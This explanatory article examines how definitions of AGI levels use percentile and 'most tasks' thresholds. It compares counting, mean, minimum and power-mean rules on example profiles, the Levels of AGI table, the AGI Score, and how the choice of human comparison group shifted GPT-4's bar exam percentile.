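# Percentile and "most tasks" thresholds in definitions of AGI levels

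## What an AGI level rule says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work people do, unlike a program that only plays chess. Researchers and companies disagree about what would count as reaching it, but many use the same kind of threshold. They say a system is AGI, or reaches some level of AGI, when it outperforms a given percentage of people on a given share of tasks, often "most" tasks. People who accept the same test results can still reach opposite conclusions about whether a system qualifies, because they interpret parts of the threshold differently.

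*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two tests. On the AIME 2025, a mathematics competition paper with 15 questions, the model scored 13.2 and the human experts averaged 6.24. This puts the model 1.99 standard deviations above the human average, or in roughly the top 3 per cent (the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average). On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the model solved 41 per cent against a human average of 64.2 per cent, which is 1.02 standard deviations below average, or roughly the bottom 16 per cent. The two results average +0.49 standard deviations, so the model reaches human level if that means an average result no worse than the human average, but not if it means matching the human average on every task.

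Two tests are far too few to settle anything about Gemini, and Morris and colleagues chose them only to illustrate a method, which assumes that human scores follow a bell curve. But the disagreement comes from the rules, so more tests would not by themselves remove it. It disappears with a better model, Gemini 3 Pro, which scores +2.29 in mathematics and +0.47 on the puzzles and passes under both rules.

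### How good, and at how many things

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the word "general" caught on in AI around 2000 among researchers who thought their colleagues had drifted into building machines for single tasks. The standard example of such machines was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

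A definition of AGI has to cover breadth, but breadth alone is easy to achieve. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of the time were already AGIs because they could discuss almost any topic, work in several languages and learn a task from a few examples. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues replied in the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024) that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is general but doesn't perform well enough. They therefore treat performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (how many tasks it does that well) as separate dimensions.

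In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd places AI systems on two scales, from narrow to general and from weak to strong. A bad chess program is narrow and weak, Deep Blue is narrow and strong, and GPT-2, an early language model, is perhaps general and weak. Both scales are continuous, so any line across them is somewhat arbitrary. Todd thinks the human level is the natural place to draw one, because an AI with a narrower range than a person's remains a tool, while one that can do nearly everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce.

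### How the wording developed

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about future arms races. This is apparently its earliest known use. Gubrud meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. The definition and examples give a list of tasks and something like a share of them, but don't specify how skilled the human is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition without "industrial or military", probably by accident, which extends it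 from two kinds of work to all work.

The term that spread came from elsewhere. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book on broadly capable AI in about 2002, with the working title "Real AI", and asking friends for something less provocative. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001. The book's criteria were some self-understanding and self-control, an ability to solve varied complex problems, and an ability to learn to solve new ones, with no human standard for comparison.

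In his doctoral work, Legg tried to define intelligence mathematically, as performance across a vast space of environments in which simpler ones count for more. But how simple an environment is depends on the abstract computer used to describe it, and the theory gives no way to choose that computer. In October 2023, Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that human intelligence in a human-like environment seemed the natural way to settle the choice. By AGI he now meant a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do". To check for it, he would run a broad suite of tests, compare the machine's results with humans', and then have people look for anything that humans typically manage and the machine does not. If a determined search found nothing, he would consider the machine an AGI for practical purposes. This is close to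 requiring success on every task anyone can think of.

By contrast, OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object in the Levels paper that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. The charter also does not specify which humans the systems must outperform. Sam Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restates OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not repeat the definition.

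Legg's own phrasing has kept changing. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, quotes him as later requiring better than typical human performance on "virtually all cognitive tasks" that humans can typically do, and complains that this moves the goalposts. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises another interview, in which Legg distinguishes two levels. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most humans typically perform, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, up to new scientific theories and symphonies. "Most" refers to people in the definition of minimal AGI, whereas it refers to work in the charter. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gives "the vast majority of cognitive tasks" as the common formula in its overview *AGI*.

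### The Levels of AGI table

The Levels paper is the best-known attempt to define AGI with numbers. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, published the first version in 2023 and the latest in September 2025. They grade systems by performance and sort them by generality into a narrow and a general column.

| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
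|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson; the best language models on short essays and simple coding | no system yet |
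| 3. Expert | at least 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | no system yet |
| 4. Exceptional | at least 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | no system yet |
| 5. Superhuman | better than 100 per cent of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; the chess engine Stockfish | no system yet (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

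The original version called Level 4 "Virtuoso", and older accounts, including Scientific American's, use that name. The examples date from 2023, before the latest version, so the empty cells reflect the state of AI at that time. They can't be used to judge the systems of late 2026, when people dispute whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, and it may do better on the rest. Morris and colleagues judged that in September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging AGI overall. They do not specify how many tasks count as "most".

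Morris and colleagues also place earlier definitions on their scale. They put Legg's definition at Competent, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim at Emerging, and OpenAI's definition at Exceptional. The last placement is a strong reading of "outperform humans" in OpenAI's charter. The charter gives no percentile, and the bar would be far lower if "humans" meant the average worker.

### Percentiles, profiles and jaggedness

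A system that beats 180 of the 200 people who sit an arithmetic test is at the 90th percentile on that test. A percentile is a position within a comparison group, so the same score can give a different percentile in a different group. Suppose that of 100 adults, 80 write fluent English and 20 write none. A system whose essays beat those of 40 of the fluent writers is at the 50th percentile of fluent writers and the 60th percentile of all the adults.

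In this example, Morris and colleagues would compare the system with fluent writers, because they take "skilled adults" to mean adults who have the skill in question. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), compare systems with a "well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues depart from their own rule when they rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, since the rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw.

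The task universe is the full set of tasks being counted, with a weight for each. If it consists of essay writing, arithmetic, translation and trip planning, all weighted equally, a system that does well at everything except trip planning succeeds on three of four tasks. If trip planning is instead listed as three tasks (route, bookings and budget), the same system succeeds on three of six.

A percentile profile is the list of percentiles that a system reaches, one for each task. For those four tasks it might be 95, 70, 55 and 20. Burnell and colleagues want such a profile over ten broad faculties:

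- eight basic ones, namely perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
- two that draw on the others, namely problem solving and social cognition

The paper distinguishes three kinds of system. The first is below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties and will probably struggle with some real work. The second is above the median on all ten, and the third is at the 99th percentile on all ten. The paper's profiles of these systems are hypothetical because several faculties, including metacognition and social cognition, lack good tests.

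*A Definition of AGI* also divides cognition into ten domains, but it combines the results into one score, which is 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 57 per cent for GPT-5. A single score makes progress easy to follow but does not show where a model falls short. Todd reports that most of GPT-5's missing 43 points were in speed, memory, vision and hearing, while its knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics were near the human level.

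That unevenness is called jaggedness, and it can only be defined relative to people. Humans are uneven too, as Morris and colleagues point out in their jaggedness paper, so a system with the same strengths and weaknesses as the human baseline counts as smooth. So does one that is equally far below people at everything. To calculate their index of jaggedness, they convert each of a system's results into standard deviations above or below the human average, cap extreme values, and take the standard deviation of the converted results. For the two tests described earlier, the index is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is better, and it is also smoother because it gained more on the puzzles than in mathematics.

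### The general form

In these terms, the common wording becomes a percentile-and-share rule, under which a system reaches a level if it is at or above percentile *p* of the comparison group on at least a share *s* of the task universe. For Competent AGI, *p* is 50 and *s* is "most". The system with the profile of 95, 70, 55 and 20 clears the 50th percentile on three of its four tasks, or 75 per cent, so it is Competent if *s* is a bare majority but not if *s* is 90 per cent. With *p* at 90, it clears only one task in four and fails under both values of *s*.

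Anyone applying the rule has to choose which people to compare against, which tasks to include, what share to require, and how to combine the results, though the short wording doesn't make these choices explicit. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds similar choices in "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" and adds the conditions of access and effort. These conditions belong with the choice of people, since people with a search engine and an extra hour are in effect a different group.

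Aguilera Briones also tested how much such choices matter by checking one claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under definitions that scored performance on tasks. It failed under DeepMind's levels, under psychometric profiles, and under definitions that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definitions, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and one person did all the scoring, so the verdicts are weak evidence about today's systems, though the disagreement among them is harder to dismiss.

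"On most tasks" means counting the tasks on which the system passes the threshold. How to combine the results is the easiest of the four choices to overlook, because the phrase doesn't sound like a choice. A task on which the system barely passes the 50th percentile counts as much as one on which it beats everybody, and a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. Averaging the results, or requiring success at every task, would be a different rule, even with the same people, tasks and scores.

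## The rule as a formula, compared with the mean and the minimum

The arithmetic behind "on most tasks" is easiest to follow on a curve. For any percentile *p*, the share curve S(*p*) is the share of tasks on which a system reaches at least *p*. Suppose that task *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, that the weights add up to 1, and that the system is at percentile *q*ᵢ on that task. Then

S(*p*) = the sum of the weights *w*ᵢ of all tasks with *q*ᵢ ≥ *p*

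and the system reaches the level if

S(*p*) ≥ *s*.

Profile A is an invented system whose percentiles on ten equally weighted tasks are 99, 99, 98, 97, 95, 92, 60, 55, 20 and 5. Its share curve starts at 100 per cent and steps down each time *p* passes one of these results.

| Percentile *p* | Tasks at or above *p* | S(*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 9 | 90% |
| 50 | 8 | 80% |
| 60 | 7 | 70% |
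| 90 | 6 | 60% |
| 95 | 5 | 50% |
| 99 | 2 | 20% |

In the Levels paper, Competent starts at the 50th percentile and Expert at the 90th. Profile A is therefore Expert if "most tasks" means 60 per cent of tasks, Competent if it means 80 per cent, and below Competent if it means 90 per cent.

### One result decides

With *n* equally weighted tasks, S(*p*) = *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of tasks at or above *p*. The condition S(*p*) ≥ *s* then becomes *k* ≥ *s* × *n*. Since *k* is a whole number, this is the same as *k* ≥ *m*, where *m* is *s* × *n* rounded up. At least *m* tasks are at or above *p* exactly when the *m*-th best result is, so to apply the rule, one can sort the results from best to worst and compare the *m*-th with *p*.

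For profile A, a share of 60 per cent makes *m* equal to 6, and the sixth-best result is 92, which is enough for Expert. At 80 per cent the level depends on the eighth-best result, which is 55, and at 90 per cent on the ninth-best, which is 20. Morris and colleagues describe their levels as setting a "minimum performance over most tasks", which is literally correct because the level depends on the lowest of the best *m* results.

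If *s* is 1, then *m* equals *n* and the rule is the minimum rule, since the worst result decides. If *s* is 1/*n*, the best result decides, so a chess program would qualify as general if chess was one of the tasks. A share near one half gives roughly the median. With eleven tasks and *s* at 50 per cent, the sixth-best result decides, which is the middle one. With ten tasks there is no middle result, and "at least half" picks the fifth-best (95 for profile A) while "more than half" picks the sixth-best (92). The dispute over whether AGI requires "most" tasks or "all" of them is therefore about which result should decide, from the median down to the minimum.

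If the required number of tasks is rounded up, a 90 per cent threshold allows no failures on a list of fewer than ten equally weighted tasks. With nine tasks, for example, 0.9 × 9 is 8.1, which rounds up to 9. Short lists are common. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes a ten-task test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage in which success on at least eight tasks counts as strong evidence of generality. This is a counting rule with *m* = 8.

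If the tasks have unequal weights, one adds up their weights instead of counting them. Suppose profile A's worst task carries 30 per cent of the weight and the other nine share the remaining 70 per cent equally, or about 7.8 per cent each. The six results above 90 then carry only 47 per cent, so A is no longer Expert at a 60 per cent share, though it is still Competent, with S(50) at 62 per cent. Splitting the weak task into several separate ones would have the same effect.

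### Two profiles under three rules

Profile B is at the 60th percentile on every one of the ten tasks. It has no outstanding results and no bad ones.

| Rule | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile | 72 | 60 |
| Minimum percentile | 5 | 60 |
| Level at a 60% share | Expert | Competent |
| Level at an 80% share | Competent | Competent |
| Level at a 90% share | below Competent | Competent |

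A is ahead under the mean rule and B under the minimum rule. Either can be ahead under the counting rule, depending on *s*.

I think the right ordering depends on what the system is for. An employer who can give the system the six tasks it does best and keep people on the other four would probably prefer A. If the ten tasks are steps in one job, and the job fails when any step fails, B is much safer.

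### The mean is the area under the share curve

The mean percentile is also a property of the share curve, namely the area under it. To see this, write percentiles as fractions, so that the 50th is 0.5, and look at a single task with percentile *q* and weight *w*. That task adds *w* to the height of the curve at every *p* from 0 up to *q*, and adds nothing beyond *q*. It therefore contributes a rectangle of height *w* and width *q*, with area *w* × *q*. Adding up the rectangles for all the tasks gives the weighted mean:

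∫₀¹ S(*p*) d*p* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ.

One can check this for profile A. The curve is at 100 per cent for the first 5 points, 90 per cent for the next 15, 80 per cent for the next 35, and so on. The areas under these steps are 5, 13.5, 28, 3.5, 19.2, 1.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 72.

The mean depends on the whole curve, the minimum is the point where the curve first drops below 100 per cent, and a percentile-and-share rule depends only on the curve's height at *p*.

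### What a pass says about the mean, and the reverse

These rules share a curve, so a result under one limits the result under the other. If a system passes at percentile *p* and share *s*, tasks with a total weight of at least *s* each score at least *p*. The remaining tasks can't score below zero, so the mean is at least *p* × *s*. For example, a system with nine results at the 50th percentile and one at zero is Competent at a 90 per cent share, and its mean is 45, the lowest possible at that level and share.

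In the other direction, suppose we know only that the mean is μ. The tasks at or above *p* have a total weight of S(*p*) and contribute at most 1 each. The rest have a total weight of 1 − S(*p*) and contribute less than *p* each. Therefore

μ ≤ S(*p*) + (1 − S(*p*)) × *p*

which rearranges to

S(*p*) ≥ (μ − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

Profile A has a mean of 0.72. With *p* at 0.5, the formula guarantees a share of at least 44 per cent, and the actual share is 80 per cent. With *p* at 0.9, the formula gives a negative number, so the mean alone doesn't guarantee that A reaches Expert level on any task.

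Turning both results around shows how much an average can settle:

| Level and share | A mean below this rules out a pass | A mean of this or more guarantees a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, 60% | 30 | 80 |
| Competent, 90% | 45 | 95 |
| Expert, 60% | 54 | 96 |
| Expert, 90% | 81 | 99 |

A mean between the two figures doesn't settle whether a system qualifies, and in most rows the gap between them is very wide. A system that averages 72 can't be Expert at a 90 per cent share, for example, but its average leaves the other three rows undecided. The system with the higher average may also be the one that fails to qualify. A system at the 100th percentile on eight tasks and the 49th on two averages 89.8 but is not Competent at a 90 per cent share, whereas the system with nine 50s and a zero averages 45 and is.

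Outsiders therefore can't apply the levels when a developer publishes only an average. Morris and colleagues suggest that the documentation for frontier models should set out the mixture of performance levels a model reaches on different tasks. A share curve would do that compactly and let readers choose their own *p* and *s*.

### What drops out of the verdict

Profile A is Expert at a 60 per cent share because of its six best results. If the other four results fell to zero, the mean would fall to 58. If they rose to 89, the mean would be 93.6. A would still be Expert at that share in both cases. In general, a system keeps its rating whatever its results on the worst 1 − *s* of the tasks, even if it fails completely at important ones.

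Results close to the threshold, however, have an outsized effect. If A's 92 were an 89, the mean would drop by only 0.3, but A would lose its Expert rating. Percentiles are estimated from a limited number of people and could easily be off by three points. The rule also gives developers a slightly strange incentive. Someone who wants to make A Competent at a 90 per cent share should work on the task at the 20th percentile rather than the one at the 5th, even if the latter is the more serious weakness.

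The counting rule's verdict depends only on the order of results. A result can be expressed as a percentile or as a number of standard deviations from the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, converting between the two never changes which results are above a threshold, so the counting rule gives the same answer on both scales. The mean rule can give different answers. For example, a system at the 75th percentile on every task has a better average than profile A in percentiles (75 against 72) but a worse one in standard deviations (+0.67 against +0.95), because the distance between the 95th and 99th percentiles is small in percentiles and large in standard deviations. Neither unit is obviously the right one for averaging, so a mean rule requires a choice of unit that a counting rule avoids.

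Extreme results can also distort the mean. Percentiles stop at 100, but many other scales have no ceiling. Suppose a system scores half as much as a typical person on nine tasks and forty times as much on the tenth. Its average is 4.45 times the human score, but a counting rule gives it only one task out of ten.

People sometimes call a rule compensatory if strength on one task can make up for weakness on another. The mean rule is fully compensatory and the minimum rule is not compensatory at all. A counting rule with a share below 100 per cent is partly compensatory, because a pass on one task can make up for a failure on another, but a wider margin on a task the system already passes cannot. Profile A needs one more pass to be Competent at a 90 per cent share, so going from the 99th percentile to the best in the world at its strongest task would not help.

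### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* contains the best-known mean rule in this area, the AGI Score. The score's ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test results go together. Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100, divided among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people know and believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules.

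| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are points for solving tasks that a well-educated adult could solve, not percentiles, but they raise the same question of how to combine them. GPT-5's total is more than double GPT-4's. Both models' lowest domain score is zero, so a minimum rule would show no progress. Under a rule that counts the domains where a model earns at least half the points, GPT-4 passes two and GPT-5 passes five.

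An advantage of the scheme is that its list of domains comes from a theory that predates the argument about AI. As Aguilera Briones points out, nobody can narrow the list after seeing how a system performs, so a system can't pass by excelling on a favourable subset. The equal weights are harder to defend, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage would lower GPT-5's score from 57 to 52. The scores also depend on who does the grading, since the paper describes kinds of task with examples and people must judge whether a system can do them.

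*A Definition of AGI* sets the threshold for AGI at a score of 100 per cent. No domain can score more than 10, so a system can reach 100 only by getting full marks in every domain. (The formula above gives the same result, since S(*p*) is 1 at every *p* if μ is 1.) The AGI Score is therefore a mean rule when people use it to track progress and a minimum rule when they use it to decide whether AGI has arrived. A score of 57 per cent shows neither that a system is "partly AGI" nor how much work remains.

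Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall with zero for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten domain scores along with the total. The same warning applies to counting rules, though their paper doesn't make this point. Such a system has full marks in the other nine domains, so it passes any rule that requires 90 per cent of domains to reach a threshold, however high the threshold is.

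How worrying this is depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. To some extent it already does. Users work around a model's poor long-term memory by putting whole codebases into its very long working memory, and models that misremember facts can look them up with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds give a misleading impression of generality. They argue that long working memories take a lot of computation and won't be enough for jobs that require days or weeks of accumulated context. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts, which fits a minimum rule better than an average.

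I think their argument is strongest when the tasks are abilities, as they are here. If the tasks are pieces of work, a workaround that gets the work done is a pass, and it is not clear why anyone should mark it down.

The website of *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there are no official scores for the models that people were calling AGI in 2026. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory if it had the right software around it, but doubted that it would reach 100 in every domain. Todd also guessed that 100 would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to write a test for.

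### Averages that give weak results more influence

Averaging and taking the minimum are the two ends of a continuous range, and Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes using a whole stretch of it. The objection to the AGI Score in that paper is that an ordinary average allows an excellent result in some domains to offset a complete failure in others. The alternative is a family of averages known as power means. For scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and an exponent *r*,

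M(*r*) = ((*x*₁^*r* + … + *x*ₙ^*r*) / *n*)^(1/*r*).

With *r* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. It is undefined at *r* = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. With *r* = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores affect very strongly, and as *r* goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence score is the average value of M(*r*) between *r* = −1 and *r* = 1.

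Lowering *r* and raising *s* both make a rule stricter. Raising *s* moves the single deciding result further down the sorted list, while lowering *r* keeps every result in the calculation and gives the weak ones more influence.

| | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0 | *r* = −0.5 | *r* = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | 72 | 65 | 55 | 42 | 29 | 53 |
| Profile B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
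| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Profile A scores higher than profile B on the ordinary mean but lower on the geometric mean. The figures for the GPT models come from Fourati, who uses a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than the sum of the published domain scores. GPT-5 scores 24 per cent on this measure, more than three times GPT-4's score but below the halfway mark.

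GPT-5's coherence score of 24 depends heavily on a technical constant. A geometric mean is zero if any of the scores is zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The published figures correspond to one millionth of full marks, which no memory test could distinguish from zero. With one hundredth of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 instead of 16, and its coherence score would be about 36.

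The measure is also extremely sensitive to a low score in a single domain. Fourati simulates a future model identical to GPT-5 except that its long-term memory storage score has risen from 0 to 30 per cent. The ordinary mean rises from 58 to 61, while the coherence score rises from 24 to about 55. The larger increase is reasonable if the lack of memory holds back everything else, but it greatly exaggerates the improvement if it doesn't.

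Fourati's case that it does rests partly on human psychology, where people good at one kind of test tend to be good at the others, and where limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back reasoning. I find this suggestive at best. A correlation between abilities in people doesn't show that a machine can't make up for a missing ability with the rest. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24 is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles (18 per cent for the Pro version and 10 per cent for another), and that GPT-4's 7 is close to its 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark. But these are only two models, each compared with a different benchmark, and there's no particular reason to expect percentages on such different scales to agree.

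The paper's second demonstration, perhaps the more useful one, applies the same averages to published scores on 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first at every value of *r*, with a coherence score of 67. The order of the models below it depends on which average is used. GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower harmonic mean (10.8 against 16.8). Two benchmarks cause the reversal. On a set of very hard mathematics competition problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.6, and on a test of understanding computer screens, they scored 3.5 and 36.2. The mathematics problems contribute more to the reversal, although the gap there is only 0.6 points, because the harmonic mean is so sensitive to scores near zero. A counting rule with a threshold of 50 would put GPT-5.1 ahead, with eleven benchmarks to ten.

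Fourati also argues against going all the way to the minimum, because it changes only when the weakest domain does. A laboratory could greatly improve nine domains without raising the minimum. Counting rules have a milder version of this problem, since an improvement changes the count only when it moves a task across the threshold.

### A floor and an average together

It is possible to require both a decent average and the absence of any very bad result. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a site where people forecast future events, does this in one of its conditions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, lists the terms in full. A single system must meet all four of these conditions:

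- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who know how to ask difficult questions try to tell it from a person, with text, images and audio
- control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions
- answer at least 75 per cent of questions correctly on every task in a question-and-answer dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, and 90 per cent on average across the tasks
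- solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each

The third condition requires an average of at least 90 and a floor of 75 on every task. The average alone would allow a system to score zero on a tenth of the tasks if it was perfect on the others, while the floor alone would allow 75 everywhere. A system that scores 80 on every task fails because its average is too low. One that scores 100 on 95 per cent of the tasks and 70 on the rest averages 98.5 but still fails, because some of its scores are below the floor. Under both requirements, high scores on some tasks can still make up for scores as low as 75 on up to 40 per cent of the tasks, provided that the system is perfect on all the others.

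These thresholds are raw accuracies, not percentiles. The only comparison with people is that at least some humans can complete each condition, which is much looser than a comparison with "skilled adults".

The four conditions combine under a minimum rule. Each is a must-pass task, meaning that failing it blocks the level whatever else the system can do. A system that easily met the other three conditions but had never controlled a robot would not count. The Turing test and the model car, however, each require only one successful demonstration. If a developer tries the car twenty times and succeeds once, the condition is met, which is the same as setting *s* to 1/*n* over *n* attempts. The terms require a system that can "reliably" pass the Turing test, but passing one sufficiently well-designed test is enough.

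## Percentile of whom: the human comparison group

The share curve starts from percentiles, but a test gives a score, such as 298 points or 41 per cent of puzzles solved. To convert scores into percentiles, Burnell and colleagues propose that testers run the system on a set of tasks, give a sample of people the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools, and calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms. A tester who recruits weaker participants, or gives them less time, raises the percentile without any improvement in the system.

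### The groups in use

In the Levels paper, Morris and colleagues compare Emerging systems with an unskilled human, and systems at Competent or above with adults who have the skill in question.

Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, which requires a broad sample. They also want the results to indicate how well a system will do in real situations, many of which depend on knowledge that people gain in adulthood and through formal education. Their compromise is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

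Some forecasting surveys compare AI with working professionals instead. Morris and colleagues suggest in their jaggedness paper that experts are the more useful comparison where safety or jobs are at stake, for example expert programmers when the concern is cybersecurity. Professionals are usually a stronger group than "skilled adults", which can include people who know how to program but don't do it for a living.

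*A Definition of AGI* uses the "well-educated adult" only as a guide to choosing tasks, which cover what well-educated people can commonly do, not the combined expertise of all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues don't test a sample of such adults, so a system's score isn't a percentile.

The widest comparison group is the whole world's population, which Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) would like to measure AI against. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, they argue that "human level" often means the level of whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or crowd workers. Comparing AI with everyone works best for abilities that most people have. If only one person in a hundred can do a task, the worst of those people is at about the 99th percentile of humanity, so almost any system that can do it would count as Exceptional.

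### How far the percentile moves

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread among the public and among skilled people, and the skilled average is one standard deviation higher. The public's 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the public average, so it is 0.28 above the skilled average, at the 61st percentile of the skilled group. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps between the two averages.

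| Percentile among the public | Skilled average 0.5 SD higher | Skilled average 1 SD higher | Skilled average 2 SD higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 | 16 | 2 |
| 90 | 78 | 61 | 24 |
| 99 | 97 | 91 | 63 |

If the skilled group's average is one standard deviation above the public's, the skilled group's 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles are the public's 84th, 98.9th and 99.96th. Reaching Competent (50th percentile) against skilled adults is then nearly as hard as reaching Expert (90th percentile) against the public. If skilled people also differ from each other half as much as the public does, the public's 90th percentile is the skilled group's 71st instead of its 61st.

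Some tasks have no obvious skilled group. Nobody solves abstract visual puzzles for a living, and it would be odd to compare a system's memory only with that of people who have good memories. A rule that refers to "skilled adults" probably compares systems with specialists on law or mathematics and with ordinary people on everything else. The percentiles in the resulting profile then mean different things, although the share curve treats them alike.

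### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known case of a percentile that depended on the comparison group is GPT-4's bar exam result. When OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, it announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the exam, which American lawyers take to be licensed, with a score around the top 10 per cent of test-takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work.

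Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of GPT-4's reported percentile. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report cited no source. The most likely basis was a set of charts that Illinois used to publish for its own, similar exam. The February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The July chart puts GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile.

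Even in July, roughly 23 per cent of candidates nationally are repeating the exam, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates alone. He assumed a bell curve, took the average (287.6) from official figures, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. He then removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark, to leave only the people who could become lawyers.

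| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The last row follows from the one above it. The pass mark is at the 31st percentile of first-time candidates, so 69 per cent of them pass. GPT-4 beats 62 per cent of them, including the 31 per cent who fail. It therefore beats 31 of every 69 who pass, or 45 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 48 per cent, which is the figure in its tables for a score of 300.)

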